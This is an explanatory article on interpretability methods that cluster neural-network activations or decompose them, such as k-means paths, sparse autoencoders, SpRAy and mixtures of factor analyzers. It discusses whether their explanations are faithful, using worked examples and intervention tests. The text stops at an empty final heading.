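# Explaining neural networks by clustering their activations or varying their weights, and whether the explanations are faithful

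## Activations, weights and what makes a decomposition faithful

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. During training, an algorithm sets these constants by running the network on examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting every constant slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to get from a question to an answer, and engineers can read every constant exactly and still not know what those steps are. Interpretability research tries to identify them. Its mechanistic branch studies the computation inside the network as well as the inputs and outputs.

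One family of methods clusters a network's activations and treats the clusters as the network's own categories. Another varies the weights along chosen directions and observes how the output changes. Both produce a tidy set of parts, but a search can find tidy parts in almost any large table of numbers. It therefore takes a further argument to show that the network computes with these particular parts.

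### Layers, weights and activations

Most networks consist of layers. A simple layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of constants c, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

h = σ(Wx + c)

The entries of W and c are the weights, or parameters, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The output h is the layer's activation, which changes with the input. Each entry of h is a neuron. If a layer has a thousand neurons, each activation is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and many inputs give a cloud of points.

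A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation per token, which also depends on the text before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, expands this sum to show that the activation at any layer equals the token's initial encoding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The activations for all tokens at one layer are the only information later layers receive, which is why so much research starts from them.

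### Ways of splitting an activation, and a way of testing the split

K-means is the simplest way to find groups in a cloud of points. The user picks a number k, and the algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each group is called a cluster, and its mean is called the centroid. The total squared distance from points to their centroids never increases from one step to the next, but the algorithm can stop before reaching the lowest possible total.

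A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a more flexible description. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of coefficients z, usually several times longer than h. A decoder then multiplies z by a matrix D, whose columns form a dictionary of directions in activation space, to get the reconstruction ĥ = Dz. Training minimises

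‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty drives most coefficients to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions. One can think of k-means as the extreme case, in which exactly one dictionary entry is active and its coefficient is always 1.

That objective does not require the directions to mean anything. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the loss would be just as low if no human could read them. A person or another model labels each direction afterwards by looking through the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common.

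Researchers usually score reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation and E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean. The score can be negative.

Ablation, by contrast, intervenes on the network as it runs. The experimenter replaces part of an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the outputs. Barez and colleagues use this to define a necessity score, the fraction of performance the network loses when the part is ablated, and a sufficiency score, the fraction it keeps when everything else is ablated.

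### What "faithful" can claim

People call an explanation faithful when its parts are the right ones, but they use the word for at least three distinct claims.

One sense of faithfulness is that the parts reconstruct the original. An SAE with 95% of variance explained is faithful in this sense, whatever its directions do in the model. In natural language autoencoders, the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise, one copy of a language model turns an activation into a few fragments of English, another copy turns the English back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for a close match. On three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstruction explains roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that the text holds enough information to pick out the activation. A sentence can do that and still be wrong about what the activation does.

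Another claim is that the parts predict the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness entirely by this kind of prediction. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without an explanation, and tries to predict what the model will do on a nearby variant of the question. If the explanation is faithful, the observer should do better with it. For clusters and SAEs, the usual test replaces the real activation with its reconstruction and counts how often the output stays the same. This counts as an intervention, but a weak one. It tests whether the parts carry enough information to produce the right output on those inputs, but gives little evidence about which of their properties the network uses.

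The most demanding claim is that the output depends on the parts in the way the explanation describes. Šekrst and Geld's exemplary case is an experiment published in 2025 by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this swap would have had a good chance of exposing the error. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate parts of Claude, so the test is only partly independent of that network.

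Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good prediction because the rest of the network can amplify small errors. Let g be everything after the layer in question. If g's output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves, then replacing the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ changes the output by at most L‖h − ĥ‖, and a small reconstruction error forces a small output error. Real networks don't provide this guarantee in general. L can be very large in some directions, and a network that picks one answer from several has a boundary at which an arbitrarily small movement changes the answer. Squared error weights all directions equally, even though g may be much more sensitive to some than to others.

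Correlation can make a property predict a network's output even when the output doesn't depend on it. If a property the network ignores usually accompanies one it uses, the ignored property will predict the output nearly as well. SAE labels have the same weakness. Researchers score a label by how well it predicts when the direction will be active, so the score can't distinguish what the direction responds to from something that tends to accompany it.

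In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a related distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the model's internal mechanisms. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

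### Clustering as a piecewise-constant model

What does a clustering assert, when someone offers it as an explanation? Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a precise answer. The clusters C₁, …, Cₖ divide the activation space into regions that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Each region has one representative μᵢ, normally the centroid. To explain what the network does with an activation h, one finds the region that contains h and reports what the network does with the representative:

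g(h) ≈ g(μᵢ) for every h in Cᵢ

The right-hand side is constant within each region, so the explanation replaces the network with a piecewise-constant function that has k pieces.

The number of clusters, k, controls how simple the explanation is. A single cluster predicts the same output for every input, while using one cluster per data point gives no error on those points but compresses nothing. For values of k in between, the approximation is good exactly where g varies little within a region. But k-means forms the regions using only the positions of the activations and the distances between them, without using g.

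Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard clustering as a primitive form of explanation. They credit it with being falsifiable, since anyone can check how often the staircase agrees with the network. But they object that it is not causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives no step-by-step chain from cause to effect, and they warn that outliers may make its predictions on new data inaccurate. This seems right for clustering on its own, though a researcher can still treat the clusters as a hypothesis and test it by intervention.

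### A worked example

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons, so every activation is a pair (a, b). The value of a is +10 or −10 and the value of b is +1 or −1, with both signs equally common for each neuron. The rest of the network uses only b and outputs its sign. In the data, a and b have the same sign 95% of the time, so (10, 1) and (−10, −1) each make up 47.5% of activations, and (10, −1) and (−10, 1) each make up 2.5%.

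With k = 2, the best k-means split is on a, because the points with a = 10 are twenty units from the points with a = −10, while the two values of b are only two units apart. In the cluster where a = 10, b averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, so the centroids are (10, 0.9) and (−10, −0.9).

The centroid reconstructs a exactly. It misses b by 0.1 in 95% of cases and by 1.9 in the remaining 5%, for a mean squared error of 0.19. The total variance is 10² + 1² = 101, so the clusters explain 1 − 0.19/101, or about 99.8%, of it.

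The clusters also predict the network's output well. If we replace each activation with its cluster's centroid, the network reads 0.9 or −0.9 in place of b's original value. It then outputs plus for every input in one cluster and minus for every input in the other, which matches its original output on 95% of inputs. A researcher who saw both results would probably write that the network sorts its inputs by a and gives one answer for each group.

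Changing a alone shows that this description is false. If it were true, changing (10, 1) to (−10, 1) would flip the output from plus to minus. The output stays plus, and changing a doesn't affect the output for any other input either. Replacing b with its value from a randomly chosen input changes the output half the time, because the new b has the opposite sign half the time.

Some interventions would have missed the mistake. Swapping one whole centroid for the other, (10, 0.9) for (−10, −0.9), would flip the output as the false explanation predicts, because the swap also changes b slightly. An intervention therefore tests a description only if it changes what the description names and leaves anything correlated with it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about an experiment with natural language autoencoders. In that experiment, editing an explanation and then steering the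 model by the resulting difference between activations changed the model's choice. This shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards some output, since each would respond to the same steering.

If the data change so that a and b are independent, but the old centroids are kept, the clusters' agreement with the network drops to 50%, which is no better than chance. The mean squared error of the reconstruction rises only to 1.81, and the clusters still explain 98.2% of the variance, so someone who monitored only the reconstruction would miss the problem.

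By contrast, the partition that correctly describes the mechanism splits activations by the sign of b and represents each group by its mean, (9, 1) or (−9, −1).

| | Split on a (what two-means finds) | Split on b (what the network uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, original data | 99.8% | 81.2% |
| Outputs kept, original data | 95% | 100% |
| Variance explained, a and b independent | 98.2% | −79% |
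| Outputs kept, a and b independent | 50% | 100% |
| Effect of reversing only the coordinate that defines the split | Output never changes | Output always changes |

The correct partition gives worse reconstruction in both cases. On the independent data it does worse than predicting the mean, because it assigns a value of a that is wrong half the time. K-means also leaves the correct partition when started from it. The point (10, −1) lies much closer to (9, 1) than to (−9, −1), so the first reassignment moves that point to the other cluster, and one step later the algorithm reaches the split on a.

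One possible repair is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This removes the size advantage of a, but the splits on a and on b then each explain 90.5% of the variance, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. Another is to use four clusters instead of two, which recovers every activation, and therefore every output, exactly. Prediction then holds on the independent data as well. However, the four clusters separate (10, 1) from (−10, 1), which the network treats the same, and discovering this requires an intervention on a.

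### Whether trained networks look like this

That example was constructed, so it doesn't establish how often variance and importance are this mismatched in real networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured case. A small network learned to classify two features of a list of binary inputs, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on held-out data, and its last step read both from the final hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. When the researchers plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variance, they formed clear clusters by the easy feature but showed little organisation by the hard one.

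This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned earlier end up accounting for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image-processing networks, so the effect is probably not specific to one small model.

The easy feature affected one of the network's outputs, whereas a in the (a, b) case affects none. So the experiment supports the claim that variance is a poor measure of importance, but it does not show that the most prominent clusters in a trained network have no effect on its output. The same worry applies to SAEs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that a squared-error loss favours high-variance features and may neglect others that the computation needs.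 In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that replacing activations with centroids in small transformers gave a model that matched the original less well on unfamiliar kinds of input.

### How much a definition can settle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi formally define explanatory faithfulness as requiring that the explanation's intermediate activations closely match the model's, layer by layer, over some distribution of data. If "closely" means squared distance, the split on a in the (a, b) example passes with 99.8% of variance explained, even though it misstates the mechanism. Their informal wording, that the steps should match the model's own, excludes it. For the formal definition to exclude it too, the measure of closeness has to give weight to whatever the later layers respond to, and finding that out takes most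 of the effort.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, are less optimistic that any single definition is enough. They study explanations that score the importance of each input feature, and prove that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is how far the prediction falls when only the highlighted features remain, another is how far it falls when those features are deleted, and the third is how well the scores predict the effect of small changes to the input. They describe faithfulness as a common but incompletely specified relation between explanation and model, so an evaluator still has to choose which comparisons to make, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

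Their formal framework covers changes to the input of a fixed model, so it does not extend directly to interventions on activations or weights. The lesson about comparisons does seem to carry over. In the example, the split on a scores 95% or 50% on the same test of prediction, depending on which data the evaluator uses. Evaluators also face choices when the parts are pieces of the weights. Researchers there distinguish parameter faithfulness, which requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the output to be preserved when supposedly unimportant pieces are removed.

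Interventions are the most relevant evidence for whether a network computes with certain parts, but both positive and negative results can mislead. The swapped centroids gave a positive result for a false description. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run through several redundant pathways, so removing a part that contributes to the output may change nothing, because another part does the same job. It is easy to see that *a* has no role when there are two neurons and a known rule, but in a network with billions of weights, an ablation that changes nothing could mean that the part is idle or that it has a backup. Telling these apart takes further ablations of several parts at once.

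## Tracing inputs through clusters of activations, layer by layer

Clustering the activations of one layer gives each input a single label. Clustering several layers gives each input a sequence of labels, which reads like a route through the network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on a dataset and record every input's activation at each chosen layer.
2. Run k-means on each layer separately and store the centroids.
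3. Run a new input through the network and find the nearest centroid at each layer.
4. List those centroids in order.

If an input's activations are nearest to centroid 2 at the first chosen layer, centroid 5 at the next and centroid 1 at the last, its path is 2 → 5 → 1. Researchers hope that a few common paths can summarize a very large number of activations, and that the network processes inputs on the same path similarly.

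### Early versions

Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, learned the clusters instead of running k-means on the raw activations. For each chosen layer they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short vector and then rebuilds it. They then adjusted the compressing half together with a set of centroids, so that the short vectors gathered around the centroids. Each input x gets a probability of belonging to each cluster zₖ, and the clusters predict its class y by

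p(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | zₖ) p(zₖ | x)

where p(y | zₖ) is how often class y occurs among the training examples in that cluster. Averaging these predictions over the layers gives a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. The layers vote separately, so this version doesn't yet use the order of the clusters.

Liu and Arık scored the surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used four layers with 15 clusters each and got a fidelity of 92.3% on test images. On CIFAR-100, with the photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, fidelity was only 61%. The network was right on only 59% of those images, so its top classes probably had similar scores on many of them, and in such cases a coarse surrogate easily differs from the network.

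Clusters in the first layer mostly grouped images by colour and outline, so a cat and a frog could share a cluster if both were greyish green. Clusters in the last layer mostly stayed within one predicted class and sometimes subdivided it, for example into horses whose bodies faced the same way. Liu and Arık also showed people a prediction alongside training images. Average trust in the prediction was 3.67 out of 5 when their method chose similar images and 2.59 when the images were chosen at random. These ratings measure how persuasive the images were, and Liu and Arık say that the prediction need not be correct.

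*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) uses plain k-means and joins the clusters into sequences, or paths. Its main example is a network that reads handwritten digits, with 30 clusters at the second layer and 15 at the third. Four paths covered 97.3% of all zeros. They started from four different clusters, which matched four styles of writing a zero, and all passed through the same cluster at the last layer before the output. İrsoy and Alpaydın interpreted the paths by looking at the images in them, but didn't measure how well a path predicts the network's answer.

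### Cluster Paths and its four metrics

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, kept this procedure and added four measurements. Path complexity is the number of possible paths, which is the product of the numbers of clusters at the L chosen layers:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

Weighted-path purity measures how far each path contains a single class. If n is the number of inputs and n(γ, j) is the number of inputs on path γ with true class j, then

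purity = (1/n) Σ_γ max_j n(γ, j)

Path agreement measures how often an input and a slightly altered copy of it fall in the same cluster across layers. It is the average over inputs of 1 − d/L, where d is the number of layers, out of L, at which the two fall in different clusters.

The last metric, decision-alignment faithfulness, measures how well a path predicts the network's output. A path is only a list of cluster labels, so the metric needs a second model to make the prediction. Kroeger and Bindschaedler write each path as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per cluster at each layer. With three clusters at each of three layers, the path 0 → 2 → 1 becomes 1,0,0, 0,0,1, 0,1,0. They then use 80% of the inputs to train a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote on an answer, to predict the network's output from these rows. Faithfulness is the share of the forest's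 predictions that match the network's output.

They also use this score to help choose k, the number of clusters. For each layer, they try a range of values and take the smallest at which faithfulness stops rising while complexity grows only slightly. The output therefore influences the number of clusters, although k-means doesn't use it to place them.

Faithfulness and purity measure less than their names suggest. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the network uses the clusters, because the forest can learn any lookup table from paths to answers. Any test of prediction has this limit. Purity is calculated from the true labels, so it partly measures the network's accuracy. If the network gives the same answer for every input on a path, and that answer is the most common true class there, the path's purity equals the network's accuracy on it.

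### A planted shortcut

To see whether paths can expose a bad decision rule, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after giving it an easier way to do so. They added an 8 × 8 pixel patch at a random position in each 32 × 32 photograph. In 90% of cases the patch was red for a cat and blue for a dog. They then clustered the activations of 10,000 training images at four layers, with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. Nearly all the images followed three of the 24 possible paths:

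| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in all but 2 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in nearly all |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

The third group probably consists of images whose patches didn't follow the rule. In the first two groups, the paths match the patch even more closely than the animal. The 52 cats on the first path were grouped with the dogs, and nearly every image on that path has a blue patch.

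When Kroeger and Bindschaedler randomised the patch colours in the test images, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, barely better than guessing, and purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54. The drop in purity looks like the drop in accuracy measured a second time, for the reason just given, though they present it as the paths collapsing once the cue is gone.

The fall in accuracy when the input was changed is the best evidence that the network relied on the patches, and measuring it required no clustering. The paths show where in the network the colours separate, and they would have pointed to the patches even if an investigator hadn't known about them. The experiment is therefore a good positive control, since a method that missed such an obvious shortcut would be of little use. But the shortcut was extremely easy to find, because it took only two values, it predicted the class almost perfectly,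 and the first three layers had two clusters each.

The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. A network might represent patch colour strongly without using it, just as most of the variance in the earlier example's two-neuron layer came from a number that had no effect on the output. A good negative control would be a network trained with patches whose colours are unrelated to the class. If its activations still clustered by colour, interpreting the paths in the same way would wrongly suggest that the network had learned a shortcut.

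Kroeger and Bindschaedler support their reading with other methods. One, deep k-nearest neighbours, finds the training images whose activations are closest to a test image's. For images with a red patch, over 90% of the neighbours also had red patches, even with randomised colours. This method uses distances between the same activations, so it has the same limitation as the clusters. Their saliency maps are more independent because they estimate how much each pixel affects the output. For red and blue patches, the maps put almost all the weight inside the patch.

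### Hair colour, and how much the last layer explains

A harder case was a network that sorts photographs of celebrities, from a dataset called CelebA, into five classes: bald, or black, blond, brown or grey hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers, starting with five clusters each. That allows 625 paths, of which 131 occurred, and the 40 most common covered about 93% of the images. Their headline result is that paths reach 90% faithfulness, but the score varied a lot with what they gave the forest:

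| Clusters given to the random forest | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 clusters in the last | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 clusters in the last | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 clusters in the last | about 90% |

The "last layer" here consists of the network's five output scores, one per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The exact scores therefore always predict the answer. Grouping them into five clusters predicts it only 71% of the time, because k-means groups scores by distance, regardless of which is highest. For example, if black hair scores 3.1 and brown 3.0, the answer is black. Swapping the two scores changes the answer to brown but barely moves the point that k-means clusters.

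The rise from 81% to 90% thus comes entirely from describing the output in more detail, and adds nothing about how the network reached that output. The 78% for the earlier layers is more relevant, but even that may overstate what the clusters show about this. By the last hidden layers, a network trained to classify has usually separated the classes, as with the zeros that converged on one cluster in İrsoy and Alpaydın's digit network. Clusters in those layers may therefore add little to the predicted class. The patch experiment is an extreme example, because the last cluster alone distinguishes the three main paths.

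The early clusters mostly divide images that get the same answer into finer groups. For example, two paths for grey hair differ only at the first clustered layer. The first path contains men and women in pictures with a yellow or pink tint, and the second contains men in formal suits. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that attire and hair shade very likely guided the decision on the second path. The images alone don't support this conclusion, because older men in portraits often wear suits and would appear in the group even if the network responded only to hair. Changing the clothes in the photographs and rerunning the network would show whether attire affects the decision.

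A way to get partway there without editing photographs comes from Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, who object that typical members of a cluster don't reveal which features made them typical. An activation h belongs to cluster c, with centroid μ_c, when for every other cluster k

2(μ_c − μₖ) · h + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖² > 0

The left-hand side is the squared distance from h to the other centroid minus the squared distance from h to c's centroid. Since this difference is linear in h, one can add the cluster assignment to the network as two extra layers and trace it back to the pixels with the methods people already use for ordinary predictions. This could show whether the suit or the hair put a photograph in its cluster, but not whether the cluster affects the network's answer.

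### Noise, a larger network and unfamiliar inputs

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also tested whether the hair-colour paths survive small changes to the image. They report 96% path agreement under random noise in their abstract, but the detailed results vary with the noise level. Agreement stayed at 97% or more up to a standard deviation of 0.10, then fell to 90% at 0.25, where the network's accuracy was still 93%. Shifting the image by up to 5% of its size reduced agreement to about 81%, with accuracy at 91%.

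They interpret the gap as an early warning, with the internal representation drifting before the answers go wrong. But k-means may instead have drawn a boundary where the network has none, so crossing it would not affect the computation. The numbers would be the same in either case, so only intervening on the activations could show which interpretation is correct.

The largest network Kroeger and Bindschaedler studied is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of small square patches. It was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They clustered the activations of three of its twelve blocks into 20 groups each and its output into 100, which makes 20³ × 100 = 800,000 possible paths. Only 28,712 of them occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. The researchers take this as a sign that the network concentrates on few routes. But some of the sparsity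 was guaranteed, because their 150,000 images could have filled at most 19% of the paths. To name the clusters, they had GPT-4o-mini compare groups of images whose paths differ at one layer. It suggested labels such as "clear-sky backdrop" and "cloudy backgrounds", which have the same weakness as SAE labels.

A rare path is a good sign that an input is unlike the training data. On three datasets, Kroeger and Bindschaedler report an AUROC of 0.97, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. The simplest baseline, the network's confidence in its top answer, scored between 0.72 and 0.96. They tuned the number of clusters on images from a collection that also supplied one of the seven sets of unfamiliar inputs, which may inflate the result slightly.

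More importantly for explanation, the detector doesn't use the paths described so far. It reduces each activation to six summary numbers (maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length) and groups these with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. These numbers don't record which neurons were active. An unusual set of them is a good reason to distrust the network's answer, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the network normally decides.

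### Whether inputs on the same path get the same treatment

Kroeger and Bindschaedler hypothesize that if two inputs follow the same sequence of clusters, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts and will treat them similarly. All of this relies on that hypothesis. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which introduces a related method for single layers, assumes that inputs with the same features activate a layer in similar ways. That is plausible, but inferring concepts from clusters requires the converse, that inputs with similar activations share the features the network uses.

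The patch experiment shows that clusters can leave out information that affects the output. In that network, the activation at one layer completely determines the activation at the next, so if the clusters captured everything that mattered, the cluster at one layer would determine the next cluster too. But the second and third paths in the table share the clusters 1 → 0 → 0 and then separate at the output, one into a group that is almost all cats and the other into a group that Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe as ambiguous. The activations at all three earlier layers contained the information that separated these paths.

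Using more clusters would reduce this problem but not remove it, and would give readers more paths to read. Kroeger and Bindschaedler accept this, and say faithfulness levels off at about 90% because the centroids discard detail.

The claim about intermediate concepts is harder to check than the claim about similar treatment, and none of the four metrics tests it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlation and contrast them with causal analysis of individual neurons. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods of association from methods that intervene, and by that distinction the paths are a method of association. A stricter test would be to replace the activations with centroids, as Friedman and colleagues did in small transformers.

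Some researchers find paths made of individual neurons by pruning, which means removing all but a small set of neurons. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, 2021) shows how this can fail, using a pruning algorithm built deliberately to find irrelevant pathways. Clusters of activations are different from individual neurons, but a plausible selection rule seems able to pick the wrong path through them too.

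### Clustering relevance maps or pixels instead

One response is to cluster something closer to what the output depends on. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It starts by giving each pixel p a relevance score R_p, such that the scores add up to the model's output for the image:

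Σ_p R_p = f(x)

SpRAy then clusters these relevance maps by linking similar ones into a graph and looking for groups with few links between them. Large gaps in the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph suggest how many groups there are. In the two-neuron example, the number that doesn't affect the output would have zero relevance, so it couldn't dominate the clusters. However, any error in the relevance scores carries over into the clusters.

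Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier and found four ways it recognised horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on a source tag in the corner, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's response, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse.

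SpRAy later showed that a neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the image, which people had missed when they inspected relevance maps by hand. This is more impressive than the earlier result because it came from a neural network and nobody had planted or suspected the cue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. As with the coloured patches, the clusters suggested what to test, and changing the input gave the causal evidence.

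A person has to look through the groups that SpRAy finds, which takes time when there are many classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) therefore ranks the classes by how cleanly their groups separate. SpRAy also works less well when few images break the shortcut. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label groups of images for several methods that correct models relying on shortcuts, with very small minority groups in the data. They found that it performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance, which are common in medical data, where an undetected shortcut could do real harm.

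*ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) addresses a different weakness, that a cluster of whole images doesn't show where the shared feature is in each image. Each layer of an image-processing network produces a rough map of the image. ECLAD enlarges these maps to the image's original size and stacks them, so that every pixel gets one long vector with information from several layers. It then clusters the pixels by these vectors. The clusters divide a new image into regions, such as the scratches and edges on a metal part, and ECLAD scores each cluster by how sensitive the network's output is to the pixels in it.

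Posada-Moreno and colleagues checked the clusters without relying on human judgement by building artificial images with a label on every pixel. They measured whether the clusters that ECLAD scores as important coincide with the parts that distinguish the classes, and they report that ECLAD does better on this than earlier methods. However, the labels are based on how they constructed the images, so if a network had learned to use something else, a correct explanation of it would score badly.

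## Dividing a language model's activation space into regions

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a single label for an activation can reveal a lot about the classifier's answer. A language model's activation has to simultaneously represent the current token, its grammatical role, the text's language and topic, and anything else that helps predict the next token. Researchers disagree about how one vector represents all of this.

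On one view, a concept is a direction in activation space. The activation for the French word "rouge" would be the sum of a vector for red, a vector for French and several others, and replacing the French vector with an English one would translate the word. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume something like this. On the other view, a concept is a region of activation space. Activations with similar content lie close together, and what the later layers compute depends on which region an activation is in.

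Describing combinations of features takes far fewer directions than regions. Ten colours, five languages and four grammatical roles need 19 directions, one for each colour, language and role, but 200 regions, one for each combination. Directions also explain how a model could handle a combination that was not in its training data.

Some evidence also supports regions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved a model's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output barely changed while the activation stayed inside a "stable region", then changed sharply at the boundary. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. However, a sharp boundary doesn't rule out that the model represents features as directions. It could add directions together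 and change its output only when the amount of one of them in the sum, such as a direction for French, passes a threshold.

### K-means as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

SAEs reconstruct activations well, which can look like evidence that activations are sums of directions. We can check this using k-means, which doesn't add directions together.

In an informal test on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance using as many clusters as the SAEs had directions, about 4,000 or 16,000. Basic SAEs explain a comparable share, though better ones often exceed 90%. In an earlier version of the result, k-means explained up to 90%, as much as SAEs that use more than 100 directions per activation. That version used a different definition of explained variance, and correcting it removed much of k-means' apparent advantage. In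 a separate test on GPT-2, an older model, k-means explained about 87% of the variance, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active directions.

A preliminary run of k-means on random data, which has no groups in it, gave 70% to 85%, close to the result for real activations. The code for that run had not been checked, and the comparison remains unresolved.

A lot depends on what the random data looked like. If Gaussian data vary equally in all d dimensions, K clusters can explain at most

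1 − K^(−2/d)

of the variance in new samples. With 16,384 clusters and 512 dimensions, this is less than 4%. With ten dimensions it is about 86%. So k-means can score highly on random data only if a few dimensions carry most of the variance. If real activations are similarly lopsided, a high score for k-means tells us about the lopsidedness and very little about whether the activations form groups. The same goes for some of the SAE's score. I.e. this is a comparison of reconstruction, and it supports neither view of concepts.

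### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give each region a shape as well as a centroid, using an older statistical model called a mixture of factor analyzers. It describes an activation x in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centroid. The matrix W_k has R columns, called loadings, which are directions in which activations in that region tend to vary. The list z holds the activation's R coordinates along those directions, and ε is independent noise in each dimension. Both z and ε have normal distributions, so each region is a Gaussian cloud with covariance

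C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share.

To assign an activation to a region, the model calculates

p(k | x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

where π_k is the overall share of activations in region k and N is the Gaussian density. This takes account of shape as well as distance. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and an equally common region B is centred at (10, 5) with a standard deviation of 1 both ways. The point (9, 0) is closer to B's centre, so k-means would assign it to B. The mixture assigns it to A, because it is less than one standard deviation from A's centre and about five from B's.

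Once the region is known, the model estimates the coordinates by

ẑ = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

which is a regression of the offset x − μ_k on the loadings, with less weight on noisy dimensions. The explanation of an activation then has two parts, the centroid μ_k and the local offset W_k ẑ. Rotating the columns of W_k leaves C_k unchanged, so the data determine the subspace that the loadings span but not the individual loadings.

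Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at two layers of each model, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten loadings per region. Each training run used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They ran k-means on 4 million sampled activations to get the initial centroids, then used gradient descent to adjust all the parameters so that the activations were as probable as possible. Like the k-means objective, this one does not depend on the model's output.

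### What the regions contain

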